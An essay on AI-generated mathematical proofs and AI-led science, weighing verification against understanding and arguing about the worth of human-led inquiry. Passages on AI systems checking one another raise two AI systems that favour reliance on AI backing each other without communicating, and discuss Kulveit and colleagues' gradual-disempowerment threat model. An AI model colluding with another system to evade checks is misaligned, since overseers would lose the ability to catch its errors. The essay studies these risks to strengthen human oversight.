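A theorem as famous as this one will attract many people willing to explain it, but most results will not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reported that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in those that did not. For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, mathematicians therefore had to find out whether the results were true as well as why.

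Suppose 20 research groups set out to understand these manuscripts, and each manuscript takes a group three months. Each group would have about 36 to study, which would take nine years. If OpenAI released another 722 every year, the 20 groups would get through only 80 a year, and it would take about 180 groups to keep up.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If a group could deal with a whole family of problems in three months, the 20 groups would need only five years. If good explanations cut the time for each manuscript to a week, the groups would finish in about eight months. Mathematicians might also decide that most of the manuscripts aren't worth the effort. Many papers written by people have hardly any readers either, but normally at least the author understands the paper, and someone who needs the result later can write to her.

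Formal proofs can themselves be overwhelmingly long. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface could be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. A disproof appeared in May 2026, and Lean FRO records that someone submitted a Lean version of 1.2 million lines in July. The length of such a file is a poor guide to how hard the mathematics is, as Sernau's team showed when they removed more than 99% of Alpöge's file.

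### What mathematicians made of it

Reactions to the October release ranged from celebration to revulsion. Hadari and Koberda describe the most enthusiastic mathematicians as welcoming an extraordinary expansion of what people know and the promise of more. Others were apathetic or uneasy. Hadari and Koberda attribute much of the unease to the results arriving faster than people could read them, largely outside the usual seminars and peer review, and without the usual evidence that somebody had understood them. Many mathematicians responded by organising seminars, writing their own expositions and looking for generalisations, but still felt that something was missing.

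Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that mathematicians who hope to learn something from a proof are deeply sceptical that an unreadable one is useful at all. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, told *Scientific American* that a proof that was both correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", because it would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that people can so far translate only in part. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, which quotes him, adds that the hypothesis has no immediate practical use. If so, mathematicians have gained the benefit of knowing the theorem is true, but not yet the benefit of understanding the proof, which may be larger.

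Timothy Gowers predicted in *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000) that computers would be better than people at proving theorems by the end of the century. Mathematicians might then be left to learn how to use the machines, which he thought would hardly be pure mathematics as people knew it in 2000. *What is good mathematics?* (2007), by Terence Tao, lists about twenty qualities, including insight, taste, clear exposition and rigour, and Lean can certify only rigour. Jacob Tsimerman's decision to stop taking graduate students is the most pessimistic of the three responses and the only one that has already changed what a mathematician does.

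Confident predictions about what AI could not do came to look mistaken. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that, even on a very optimistic view, there was "no pathway" from the approaches of that time to the hypothesis. He may have been right about those approaches, since Alpöge used a different one, but the announcement came only about three months later.

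The reverse case appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Hadari and Koberda mention that the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers then used AI to look for problems in it. Masullo can presumably explain his argument, but nobody has verified it. Mathematicians would once naturally have waited to learn whether such a manuscript was correct. Now that they have a certified proof, they may wonder whether to spend months reading Masullo's.

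### Whether AI can supply the explanations too

If AI can find a proof, it may also be able to explain it, so the gap between verifying a proof and understanding it might be short-lived. The August result is encouraging, since Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians studied and validated Claude's proof, then wrote a concise, informal note setting it out for experts. They were able to understand the proof perhaps because it drew on decades of work that specialists already knew.

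AI has also helped people explain and shorten the Riemann proof. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and had a 164-page first version ready the day after the announcement. Volunteers who tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code removed only about 8% of it, according to ITHome, and their version never compiled. Sernau and Claude expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across file boundaries and condensed it again. They also replaced some steps with new arguments. A programmer who was working on his own short version with an OpenAI model complained that he was about 70% done when Anthropic, with far more computing power, finished first. Even the work of making a proof easier to understand may go to whoever can pay for the most AI.

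But the shortened version was still code, and no mathematician had read it through when Sernau's team released it. Two other projects have produced expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages in ordinary mathematical language. Root.cz notes that AI did much of the writing and that nobody had completed a full independent review. Lean checks only the code, so an AI could describe a valid proof wrongly, and a reader would have to compare the prose with the code to find out.

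Someone also has to read the explanations, and at ten pages a day the longer exposition would take about 170 working days. AI could write shorter ones, answer questions about them and point out the important ideas. The experiments on learning suggest that this can work, though many people will settle for the answer if nothing depends on their understanding it. AI will probably make explanations much easier to find, but a mathematician will still need time and a reason to study them.

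### Whether other sciences resemble mathematics

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can verify a proof without experiments. A biologist who gets a promising drug from an AI system has no equivalent of Lean to check it. She has to test the drug in cells, then animals, then patients, which takes years. If AI systems propose hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them, biology will build up a backlog of unverified claims long before it has 722 verified ones that still need an explanation. Biologists would have more time to think about each finding that passed testing, though they might use that time to run more trials.

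A result in biology could also be harder to explain than a proof. Every step of the Riemann proof is in the files, so a mathematician who gets stuck can look up exactly what follows from what. A successful trial shows that a drug works but not why, and rereading the data may not reveal the reason. Researchers have to design new experiments to find the mechanism, as they are still doing with lithium.

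Other sciences have more experience with unexplained results. A doctor can help a patient with a treatment that nobody fully understands, and most patients would want her to. A pure mathematician who cannot explain a theorem often has little else to offer, which is partly why mathematicians were so quick to notice the gap between verifying a proof and understanding it. There will be less pressure to close that gap in medicine or engineering, where an unexplained result can be useful immediately.

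## Error correction and self-government as reasons for human-led inquiry

Some people value understanding for its own sake, but Heidari and Mohseni also give two more practical reasons to find out how a treatment works, even when it is already known to work. A community that understands what it relies on can notice and correct mistakes, including those of its AI systems. It can also decide together what to pursue, which they call collective self-determination. Both reasons treat human inquiry as a means to something else, so they would be much weaker if a community could get the same benefits another way with fewer resources.

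### Why a second opinion from AI may not help

Suppose an AI system recommends a dose of a new drug, and the hospital asks the same system whether the dose is safe. If it misjudged how fast the kidneys clear the drug, it will probably repeat the mistake when it checks the dose. Heidari and Mohseni add that a system may be more accurate than researchers in familiar fields but not in new ones, and that accuracy doesn't show whether it pursues human ends. They conclude that people need a check that does not rest wholly on the systems being checked, which for now means having people who understand the work.

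An example with invented numbers illustrates how much independence matters. Suppose an AI produces a million findings, and 1% of them are wrong. A second AI checks them and catches 99% of the errors it can recognise.

| Check | Wrong findings that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| An AI that can recognise every kind of error | 100 |
| An AI that cannot recognise half of the errors, because it shares the flaw behind them | 5,050 |
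| The same flawed AI, then people who catch 80% of what it missed | 1,010 |

Running the flawed checker again would remove almost none of the errors it had left. People catch a smaller share of errors than the AI catches of those it can recognise, but they are still useful because they don't share its flaw. They could never check a million findings, but they could check 1,000 chosen at random from those the AI had passed. About five of these would be wrong and people would catch about four, which is enough to show that there is a problem.

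People lose this advantage if they let the AI's answer influence their own. In a 2023 study that Heidari and Mohseni cite, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hospital that has a doctor approve every AI reading may therefore have a much weaker human check than its staff believe.

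### When scientists overestimate what they understand

People also need to know the limits of their understanding. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI makes those limits harder to see. One risk is an "illusion of explanatory depth". A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may think she understands it, although even a very accurate model can work quite differently from the process that produced the data. People make similar mistakes without AI. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, though nobody had explained it to them.

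Scientists may also mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses worth testing. Some researchers want to replace human participants with simulated ones, which could answer thousands of questionnaires about loneliness overnight. Studies that require a researcher to spend months visiting lonely people would then look slow and expensive, and might become rare. Messeri and Crockett describe a similar change when social scientists moved their studies online. Researchers began to rely more on what people said about themselves and less on measures of what people did, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website.

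Messeri and Crockett describe another illusion, that AI has no point of view or can represent everyone's. They compare this to the time when scientists had such similar backgrounds that they mistook their shared outlook for a neutral one. The mistake became apparent only after people from other backgrounds joined them.

They call the overall danger a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. If every laboratory uses the same AI tool, a fault in the tool affects them all, and nobody is working in a different way that might expose it. Papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't show that those papers contain more errors.

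Messeri and Crockett don't think better models would solve the problem, because it comes from how people trust their tools, and people may trust a more impressive tool more. They consider the risk low when a researcher could have done the task herself with enough time. But even competent users can contribute to a monoculture, because AI lets them publish more than colleagues who work in other ways.

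Much of their evidence comes from internet searches and laboratory volunteers rather than from scientists using AI at work. More capable AI systems might also provide variety, as Heidari and Mohseni accept, by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. That variety wouldn't show whether a scientist could explain a result herself, but she could easily check by trying to write out an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil, who identified the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to do this.

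### Whether AI systems could check one another

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that using AI systems from different companies protects against shared flaws less than one would hope. It compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Those models are now out of date, but companies still train their models on much of the same text, which is one likely cause of the similar mistakes.

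Human scientists read the same textbooks too, and they still correct one another. Developers could train a checking system on different data, reward it for finding faults, and plant errors to test whether it catches them. It seems that AI systems could, in principle, become as independent of one another as scientists are.

It is hard to know whether one AI is a reliable check on another. If people ask a third AI whether the first two are independent, they have the same question about the third. If they test the checker by planting errors themselves, they need to know enough about the subject to invent mistakes that a real system might make. Checking a system's aims is harder still, because two systems that both favoured conclusions encouraging reliance on AI could support each other without communicating.

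Experiments offer a check that comes from neither people nor AI. A bridge holds or collapses regardless of what anyone predicted. But somebody has to decide what to measure, and a drug trial that measures only heart attacks will not reveal memory loss.

Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out counting AI systems as members of the scientific community if they can criticise one another's claims, since communities decide whom to admit and have changed their minds before. They object that current systems have no reputation to lose and that nobody can discipline them as one would a colleague, although people can hold their developers to account. They also argue that understanding serves human ends only if humans have it. This is a good argument for self-government, but it doesn't bear on catching errors, which AI members might do very well.

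Error correction therefore seems to justify keeping enough skilled people to test the checkers, rather than having people lead every investigation. This group could be much smaller than today's scientific workforce, but it would still need to do some research itself, or it might have trouble training its successors.

### If the system fails or disappears

A community might also lose an AI system it depends on. The company that runs it could go bankrupt, a government could ban its export, or engineers could find a flaw so serious that they had to switch it off. Heidari and Mohseni argue that, in extreme cases, human survival depends on people being able to reconstruct, revise or replace such systems.

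But people don't usually prepare for failures by keeping up the old method. Hospitals prepare for power cuts by installing generators rather than training surgeons to operate without electricity. A community could likewise store copies of several AI models on computers in different countries. The copies wouldn't lose knowledge over time, as people do. They would protect the community well if a supplier cut off access, but not if they all shared a flaw.

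Sometimes people decide that an old skill is worth keeping. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation. A short course is enough because the method hardly changes. A scientist needs years of training and has to keep up with her field, so a reserve of people who could take over from AI would have to be working scientists.

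Keeping human experts in reserve in case AI fails is expensive, and how many to keep depends on how likely a failure is and how long people could wait for a repair. A society might reasonably pay for reserves in medicine, agriculture and computing, where a gap of a few years could kill people, but not in cosmology, where people could wait. So the need for resilience is a good reason to keep some scientific fields in human hands, but not all of them.

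### Who controls a science that nobody understands

In their 2025 *Science* article *After science*, Evans and Duede describe a "curious inversion". Curiosity used to lead people to understand nature, and understanding often gave them more control over it. With AI, people are starting to gain control faster than understanding, and sometimes without any understanding. Evans and Duede worry that this could weaken the curiosity that leads scientists to new questions. They note that only a few developers have tried to build curiosity into scientific algorithms, and conclude that whatever comes after science will have to rely increasingly on human curiosity. If few have tried, though, the lack of curious machines may be temporary.

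Control over nature is also power over other people, for example when only one company can make a vaccine that everybody needs. As long as making new things required human understanding, scientists held some of that power because they could refuse to help. Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer close to building a bomb. The project continued without him, but it could not have continued if most of his colleagues had left too. If AI did all of a government's research, scientists could not stop a project by leaving it.

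Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process across society, which they call gradual disempowerment. People influence large institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need human labour and thought. A state that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but it has less reason if most of its income comes from companies staffed by AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence this way without a sudden AI takeover, and that making each system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent it, because the owners would still compete with one another. Their paper mainly covers the economy, culture and the state. Heidari and Mohseni apply the argument to science, warning that a society that no longer understands what it relies on will gradually cede control to it.

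Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as if it developed by itself and society had to follow. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks history makes this implausible. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Expectations about AI could similarly set off political conflict long before AI could do everything people feared.

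Jedlička is probably right that people would resist losing their jobs or their votes. Science may be different because the losses are harder to see. If AI took over research and medicines kept improving, most people would have no obvious reason to protest, and anyone who did would need to know enough to explain what was wrong. His objection makes disempowerment look less inevitable, but it depends on people still being able to understand and contest what AI does.

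### Freedom under a reliable master

Hadari and Koberda object to total dependence on AI even if it never goes wrong. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom means not being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Hadari and Koberda suggest that a community is in a similar position if it depends entirely on AI systems that it cannot question, scrutinise, replace or govern.

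Some advocates of human-led inquiry want communities to have epistemic self-governance, meaning the ability to choose their own questions and standards and to control what they depend on for knowledge. They don't want people to do everything for themselves, which would be impossible.

One weakness of the comparison is that a master is a person with a will. Gravity, for example, doesn't make anyone unfree in Pettit's sense, even though nobody can escape it. If an AI has no will of its own, the potential master is the company or government that controls it, and the remedy could be political. Competition between suppliers, public ownership or open models might limit the owner's power without people having to do the science themselves.

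But people cannot use such powers well if they don't understand what they are governing. A committee that could replace one AI system with another would still have to judge which was better. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes a related point about the "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated process. That person may have no real influence over the system or understanding of it, and so very little control. The paper treats control as a matter of degree, which seems right. A community with political power over its AI and a modest number of experts would not have complete control, but it would be far better off than Pettit's slave.

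### If AI were reliable and on our side

Heidari and Mohseni concede that error correction would become a weaker reason for human-led inquiry if people could show that AI pursued human ends, but they think self-determination would matter as much as before.

The concession may be smaller than it sounds, because engineers who had shown that one model was safe might have to start again with the next, and they would need people who understood the evidence. But if they permanently settled whether AI models were safe, there would be little reason to employ human checkers, and stored copies would remove most of the risk of losing the system.

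Whether self-government would still matter depends partly on whose ends the AI served. An AI that faithfully served its owner would leave everyone else at least as exposed to the owner as before. One that served everybody would be like a kind master who could never change his mind. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go would have no remaining objection, but Pettit's followers could still object that people were being ruled, however well. Many of us would not mind that if the AI were timing traffic lights, but would mind if it were deciding what sort of society we should live in. So if AI is reliable and benevolent, the case for self-government is strongest for questions about what people should want, and weak for questions such as which molecule blocks an enzyme.

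### The cost in lives

An instrumental argument has to include the drawbacks of human-led inquiry as well as its benefits. Suppose that a disease kills 100,000 people a year and that research done entirely by AI would bring a cure two years sooner than research led by people. Insisting on human-led research would then lead to 200,000 more deaths. It would be very hard to justify the delay to the families of the dead by saying that scientists had needed the time to understand the cure.

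Heidari and Mohseni's main reply is that nobody has to wait, because doctors could use a cure once it had passed clinical trials, even if nobody could explain it yet. If the AI finds the cure and humans only have to explain it afterwards, the 200,000 people live.

They also argue that people are less able to anticipate or correct the consequences of using something nobody understands. This is fair, but it is a reason to study the treatment rather than to withhold it from someone who will die without it.

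The main reply works only if human leadership doesn't slow down the search itself. Heidari and Mohseni also want researchers to choose which hypotheses to pursue, and to adopt a method only once they understand it well enough to judge whether it suits the problem. If the fastest route to the cure uses a method that would take two years to understand, the cure is delayed again. They accept that in an extreme emergency a society may put speed first, even in how it does the research. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year and tuberculosis more than a million. If 100,000 deaths a year count as an emergency, much ordinary medical research will qualify too, and if they don't, following the principle means accepting the 200,000 deaths.

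Even if every cure arrives on time, money spent on understanding results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones, as Heidari and Mohseni admit. Suppose that explaining one cure delays a cure for an equally deadly disease by six months, and that 50,000 people die as a result. Suppose also that the first cure has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 400,000 people before doctors noticed, and that understanding the cure would halve that chance. The research would then save 20,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay would kill, so it would have been better to look for the next cure. If the defect could kill two million people, the research would save 100,000 lives on average and be well worth the delay.

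Nobody knows the real numbers, and they will differ between treatments. The calculation supports concentrating on findings whose failure would be catastrophic, as Heidari and Mohseni recommend, but not trying to understand everything. They say that the reasons for valuing understanding justify the remaining harm. Safety can justify it in a straightforward way, because some lives are lost and others saved. It is much less clear that a community may let people die so that it can govern itself. Societies do accept some deaths for the sake of self-government, for instance when they debate a public health law instead of letting an official impose it at once. But the people at risk can normally take part in that debate, whereas many of the patients who would die waiting for a cure live in countries with little say over research.

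### Who should decide what to study

AI might be better than people at deciding what research to do. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists and funders already choose most questions without consulting the people affected. A system with perfect information about everyone's values might fund a treatment for chronic back pain instead of another telescope if millions of people would prefer that.

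Heidari and Mohseni would welcome such a system as an adviser, but they deny that it could make the decision, because they don't think people's values are fixed facts to be discovered. They rely on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that what counts as important in science depends on human interests, and that the people affected should settle it by deliberating. In his ideal version, they revise their wishes as they learn what the research could achieve and what other people need, so someone who first wanted a telescope might come to prefer the treatment for back pain.

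Heidari and Mohseni also compare choosing research aims to holding an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, officials could not just declare the winner and skip the vote, because the winner's authority comes from people having deliberated and voted. They think the choice of research aims gets its authority in the same way.

Kitcher's account supports the case for human-led inquiry less than it appears to. He wanted a society's research to match what ideal deliberations would have decided, but he did not require the society to hold those deliberations, which would be impossibly demanding. An AI that could predict the outcome would seem to satisfy him without anyone deliberating. A different problem with the election analogy is that almost nobody now votes on research. If decisions by officials and committees have enough authority today, it is hard to see why better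 decisions by an AI would have too little.

The best response may be that there is often no single outcome to predict. What people decide after talking can depend on who spoke first and which examples they heard. An AI that chose one of several possible outcomes would be making the decision rather than forecasting it. Where people would reach the same conclusion however the discussion went, this reply doesn't apply, but letting the AI choose may do little harm. Heidari and Mohseni would themselves let people delegate many routine choices, as long as people set the standards for judging AI proposals, can reject those proposals, and can explain why they accepted the ones they did.

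### Taking a machine's word about right and wrong

If an AI were also better than people at moral reasoning, they could ask it whether eating meat is wrong or how much they owe to future generations. *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), by the philosopher Alison Hills, is about relying on other people, but it helps explain what could be unsatisfactory about the AI's answers. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

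Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone else or work out whether wearing leather shoes is also wrong. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Eleanor gave up meat because her friend told her to, and that reason has nothing to do with animals.

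Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) replied that taking moral advice is often right, particularly for someone whose own judgement is likely to be biased. A slave owner in 1780 who hears from a trustworthy friend that slavery is wrong, but cannot follow the argument, ought to free his slaves that day. They have much more at stake than he does, and would hardly want him to keep them until he understood why slavery is wrong. Hills's view is most convincing as a reason for him to keep thinking after he has freed them. This is close to Heidari and Mohseni's advice to use the cure first and study it later.

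Moral advice differs from medical treatment in that no clinical trial can show whether a moral claim is true. Sarah McGrath has raised this problem for human moral experts. People can test a weather forecaster against the weather, but they can test a moral adviser only against moral judgements they already trust. If an AI always agreed with those judgements, it would seem reliable but teach people nothing new. If it disagreed, they would have to decide whether the AI or their own judgement was wrong, and they could only do that by thinking about the question themselves. People therefore have a reason to keep thinking about morality even if they care only about getting the right answer.

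### Taking time before irreversible choices

Some decisions about values could be impossible to undo. If people settled other planets under one political system, or permanently changed human nature, later generations might be unable to correct any mistake. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), therefore favour a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end its future, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best. Ord imagines people doing this alongside other projects, such as pursuing knowledge and justice.

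One argument for waiting is that people in the past were confident in moral views that almost everyone now rejects, such as the acceptability of slavery, and we are unlikely to be the first generation without such errors. AI could greatly improve our reflection by finding objections and inconsistencies. But if people simply accepted the conclusion AI gave them, all of humanity would be in Eleanor's position, with McGrath's problem of how to tell whether the adviser was right.

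The economist Robin Hanson made perhaps the best objection in 2021, when he called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea". Nobody could be allowed to take an irreversible step during it, so someone would need the power to stop anyone on Earth and perhaps beyond it. A government that strong would itself be dangerous, and a long worldwide discussion under its supervision might produce conformity instead of insight. MacAskill recognises part of this problem in what he calls the lock-in paradox, in which a society may have to fix some of its institutions in place to keep people from fixing their values too early. A more modest proposal would be to delay only the few irreversible choices and let people experiment with everything else, but this would still require some way to stop anyone who tried to make one of those choices early.

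## Whether human inquiry is valuable in itself

If AI became reliable, served everyone's interests and did every intellectual task better than any person, most of the practical reasons for human-led inquiry would disappear. For example, people would no longer need to understand a cure in case it failed. Anyone who still wanted people to inquire would have to show that inquiry has final value, meaning that it is good for its own sake and not only for what it produces.

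*The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a written conversation between two mathematicians, calls this kind of assumption the Solved Axiom: an AI can solve alone any problem that it could solve together with a person. Koberda and Kontorovich compare it to chess tournaments in which people teamed up with computers. The computers soon became so strong that a team tended to lose if its human overruled the machine. They also grant that the AI would explain its results and choose questions better than any person. Hadari and Koberda use a harsher version, in which much of mathematics is permanently beyond human understanding, however well the AI explains it.

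AI may never get that far. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that the creative core of mathematics is discovering concepts, and that human intelligence includes judgement and imagination that standard measures miss. Kontorovich doesn't expect the Solved Axiom to become true in the foreseeable future either, but he and Koberda accept it for the sake of argument, much as Heidari and Mohseni do with their oracle.

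When the benefits of inquiry came together, people could easily avoid asking which of them made it valuable. A mathematician who proved an important theorem had usually worked hard, understood the result, proved it first and shared it with colleagues who cared. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says that mathematicians have long used some of their aims as proxies for others without thinking the distinctions through. Four things in particular might have final value, and an oracle would affect each differently: having understanding, achieving it oneself, being first to discover something, and belonging to a community of inquirers.

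*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, from the newsletter cichicago, claims that science is not inherently valuable, since trees and bacteria place no value on discoveries and its worth comes from human priorities. But even if only people value inquiry, they could still value it for its own sake, as they value their friends.

### Understanding what a machine found first

In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks, because someone who understands a subject grasps how its parts fit together. He imagined a reader who learns from a book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America, and can answer any question about it correctly. Kvanvig thinks she understands the history even if she picked an accurate book by luck, because understanding depends on her grasp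 of the subject and not on how she came by the book.

If Kvanvig is right, an AI that explains things well doesn't threaten this value. A child who learns why there are seasons gains something even though millions of people understood it before her, and it makes little difference whether a parent or a chatbot explained it. The oracle doesn't explain anything, but people keep the understanding they already have. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on what would be left for people if no work were needed, the philosopher Lederman agrees that understanding some truths, such as those about mathematics or the nature of our existence, is plausibly good even if something else reached them first.

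Some mathematicians think human understanding has always been the aim of their work. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its residue. Kontorovich goes further, saying that mathematics has value only to the extent that it exists in human minds. He imagines an AI writing thousands of stories as moving as Harry Potter that nobody ever reads, and asks who would pay the electricity bill. Koberda replies that an unread theorem still has potential value, and that an AI might use it to build something people need. Both can be right, because a theorem that nobody understands may be very useful without being valuable in itself.

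In Hadari and Koberda's harsher version, people could not understand the most advanced results at all, but the mathematics within their reach would still be far more than anyone could learn in a lifetime. Each person already understands only a tiny part of mathematics, so it is hard to see this as a loss of understanding for any one person.

### Why people might want to work it out themselves

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard values understanding because it is an achievement, which he defines as a success that comes from a person's own ability and either takes considerable skill or overcomes a real obstacle. In *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010), written with Alan Millar and Adrian Haddock, he gives the example of a father who tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no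 idea how wiring could start a fire. He would have to make that connection himself. Pritchard argues that achievements have final value, meaning they are valuable for their own sake, and that understanding therefore does too. Heidari and Mohseni rely on much the same idea when they call understanding an achievement that is valuable in its own right.

The argument that understanding is valuable because it is an achievement is harder to defend when the teacher is very good. If an AI explains eclipses so clearly that anyone can understand them in thirty seconds, that understanding is hardly an achievement. Kvanvig could say that nothing important is missing. Pritchard would have to say either that this understanding is less valuable or that it took more skill than it seems.

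Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) argues that an achievement has to be difficult, that difficulty consists in effort, and that intense effort is valuable because it exercises a person's will. An AI that finds a problem easy doesn't make it easier for a person who works without help, just as a helicopter flying overhead doesn't make a mountain easier to climb. So achievement would remain open to anyone who chose not to consult the AI.

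Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument that people want to do things as well as enjoy them. Someone in the machine would float in a tank and have any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to actually write the novel. The oracle does not deceive anyone and its vaccines are real, so it is closer to what Nozick called the result machine, which brings about in the world whatever result a person's own efforts would have produced. He found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them.

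Nozick's examples don't show that research is one of the things people need to do themselves. Someone could refuse the result machine because she wanted to raise her own children and cook her own meals, but still be happy to let it do physics. Sasha Mudd defends learning in particular, arguing in Prospect that people value working hard to gain knowledge apart from what the knowledge lets them do, and that learning teaches them to cope with frustration and examine their prejudices. But people could also learn patience by playing the violin, so the case for inquiry has to rest on something the violin doesn't offer, most obviously an understanding of the world.

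### Being first

An oracle does the most damage to people's chance of being the first to discover something. Lederman, who grew up admiring polar explorers and scientists, recalls Robert Falcon Scott's arrival at the South Pole in January 1912. Scott found Roald Amundsen's flag already there and was devastated at arriving "without the reward of priority". If AI explores every part of mathematics and science first, people can no longer lead lives devoted to discovery.

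Lederman concludes that if AI took over discovery from humans, we would not lose something valuable in itself. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved a great many lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we would not think Fleming's life had gone any worse. On this view, a discovery matters because of the joy it brings, the understanding it gives and the problems it solves.

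A simpler example supports him. Anyone can multiply two random forty-digit numbers and almost certainly be the first person to know the answer, but nobody would admire them for it. Being first seems to matter only when the discovery matters, and then it may matter because the discoverer gave people something they lacked. Amundsen's reaching the South Pole first made little difference to anyone but his rival Scott, whereas Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved patients who would otherwise have died.

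If AI took over research, researchers might most miss contributing something that other people lack. The AI researcher Julian Togelius heard speakers at a conference in December 2025 discuss replacing people at every level of science, and he stood up and told them that what they were doing was evil. In *Please, don't automate science!* (2025), he writes that expanding humanity's collective knowledge is perhaps the most meaningful thing people can do. He objects to "strong science automation", which would make people redundant, but not to "weak science automation", in which they keep important roles and which he works on himself.

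One of the speakers asked Togelius whether he would really choose the joy of doing science over a cure for cancer. He answered that people would cure cancer eventually, and that curing it sooner was not worth giving up doing science forever. That delay could lead to an enormous number of deaths, and it is hard to see how researchers' sense of purpose could outweigh them. His argument is much stronger once there is nothing urgent left to cure, but by then a person's contribution would also do less good.

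An oracle answers only what people ask, so someone could still be the first to answer a question that nobody has put to it. AI that chooses its own questions and publishes the answers, as OpenAI's unreleased model did with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, leaves less room for this. Hadari and Koberda think it plausible that mathematics has endlessly many interesting results, so even such an AI would presumably miss some. But people would then be filling gaps the AI had left, and Togelius says he would find no satisfaction in that.

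### Belonging to a community of inquirers

Some of the value of research seems to lie in doing it with other people. Information Matters' *In Defense of Human Led Science* (2026) distinguishes doing science from producing it. It gives the example of an experienced reviewer who recognises a promising idea in a flawed paper, or encourages a struggling student while steering her elsewhere. A faster way to produce papers would leave that out. Lederman describes his work as a backwater, but he understands enough of what others are doing to feel part of humanity's effort to learn about the world. He fears losing that feeling if AI's projects become as alien to people as human projects are to a cockroach.

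An oracle would remove a reason for attending seminars, because nobody would need a colleague's help to find an answer. Kontorovich thinks people will come anyway, because he assumes that most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people. He calls this the Learning Axiom, and his main evidence is how much children disliked lessons over Zoom during the Covid pandemic. Koberda is less sure, because an AI as capable as the one they imagine might be better company than any human teacher. Programmers have also been asking one another fewer questions, which suggests that people stop consulting one another quite readily, at least when they mainly want an answer.

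A person who wants to solve problems without AI can do so, but nobody can sustain a community alone. A mathematician loses her seminar if most of her colleagues stop attending, even if all of them would have preferred to keep it going.

*Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000), a very short story published in *Nature*, imagines a human scientific community that survives being overtaken. It takes the form of an editorial in a future journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", who are far more intelligent than ordinary people, now make the discoveries and pass them directly from brain to brain in a form that ordinary people can't take in. Human scientists have turned to interpreting metahuman writings and inventions, which the editorial calls hermeneutics, the study of how to interpret texts. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*,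 read Chiang's fiction through postcolonial theory, an approach that suits a story about people trying to keep their own scientific tradition beside a far more powerful culture.

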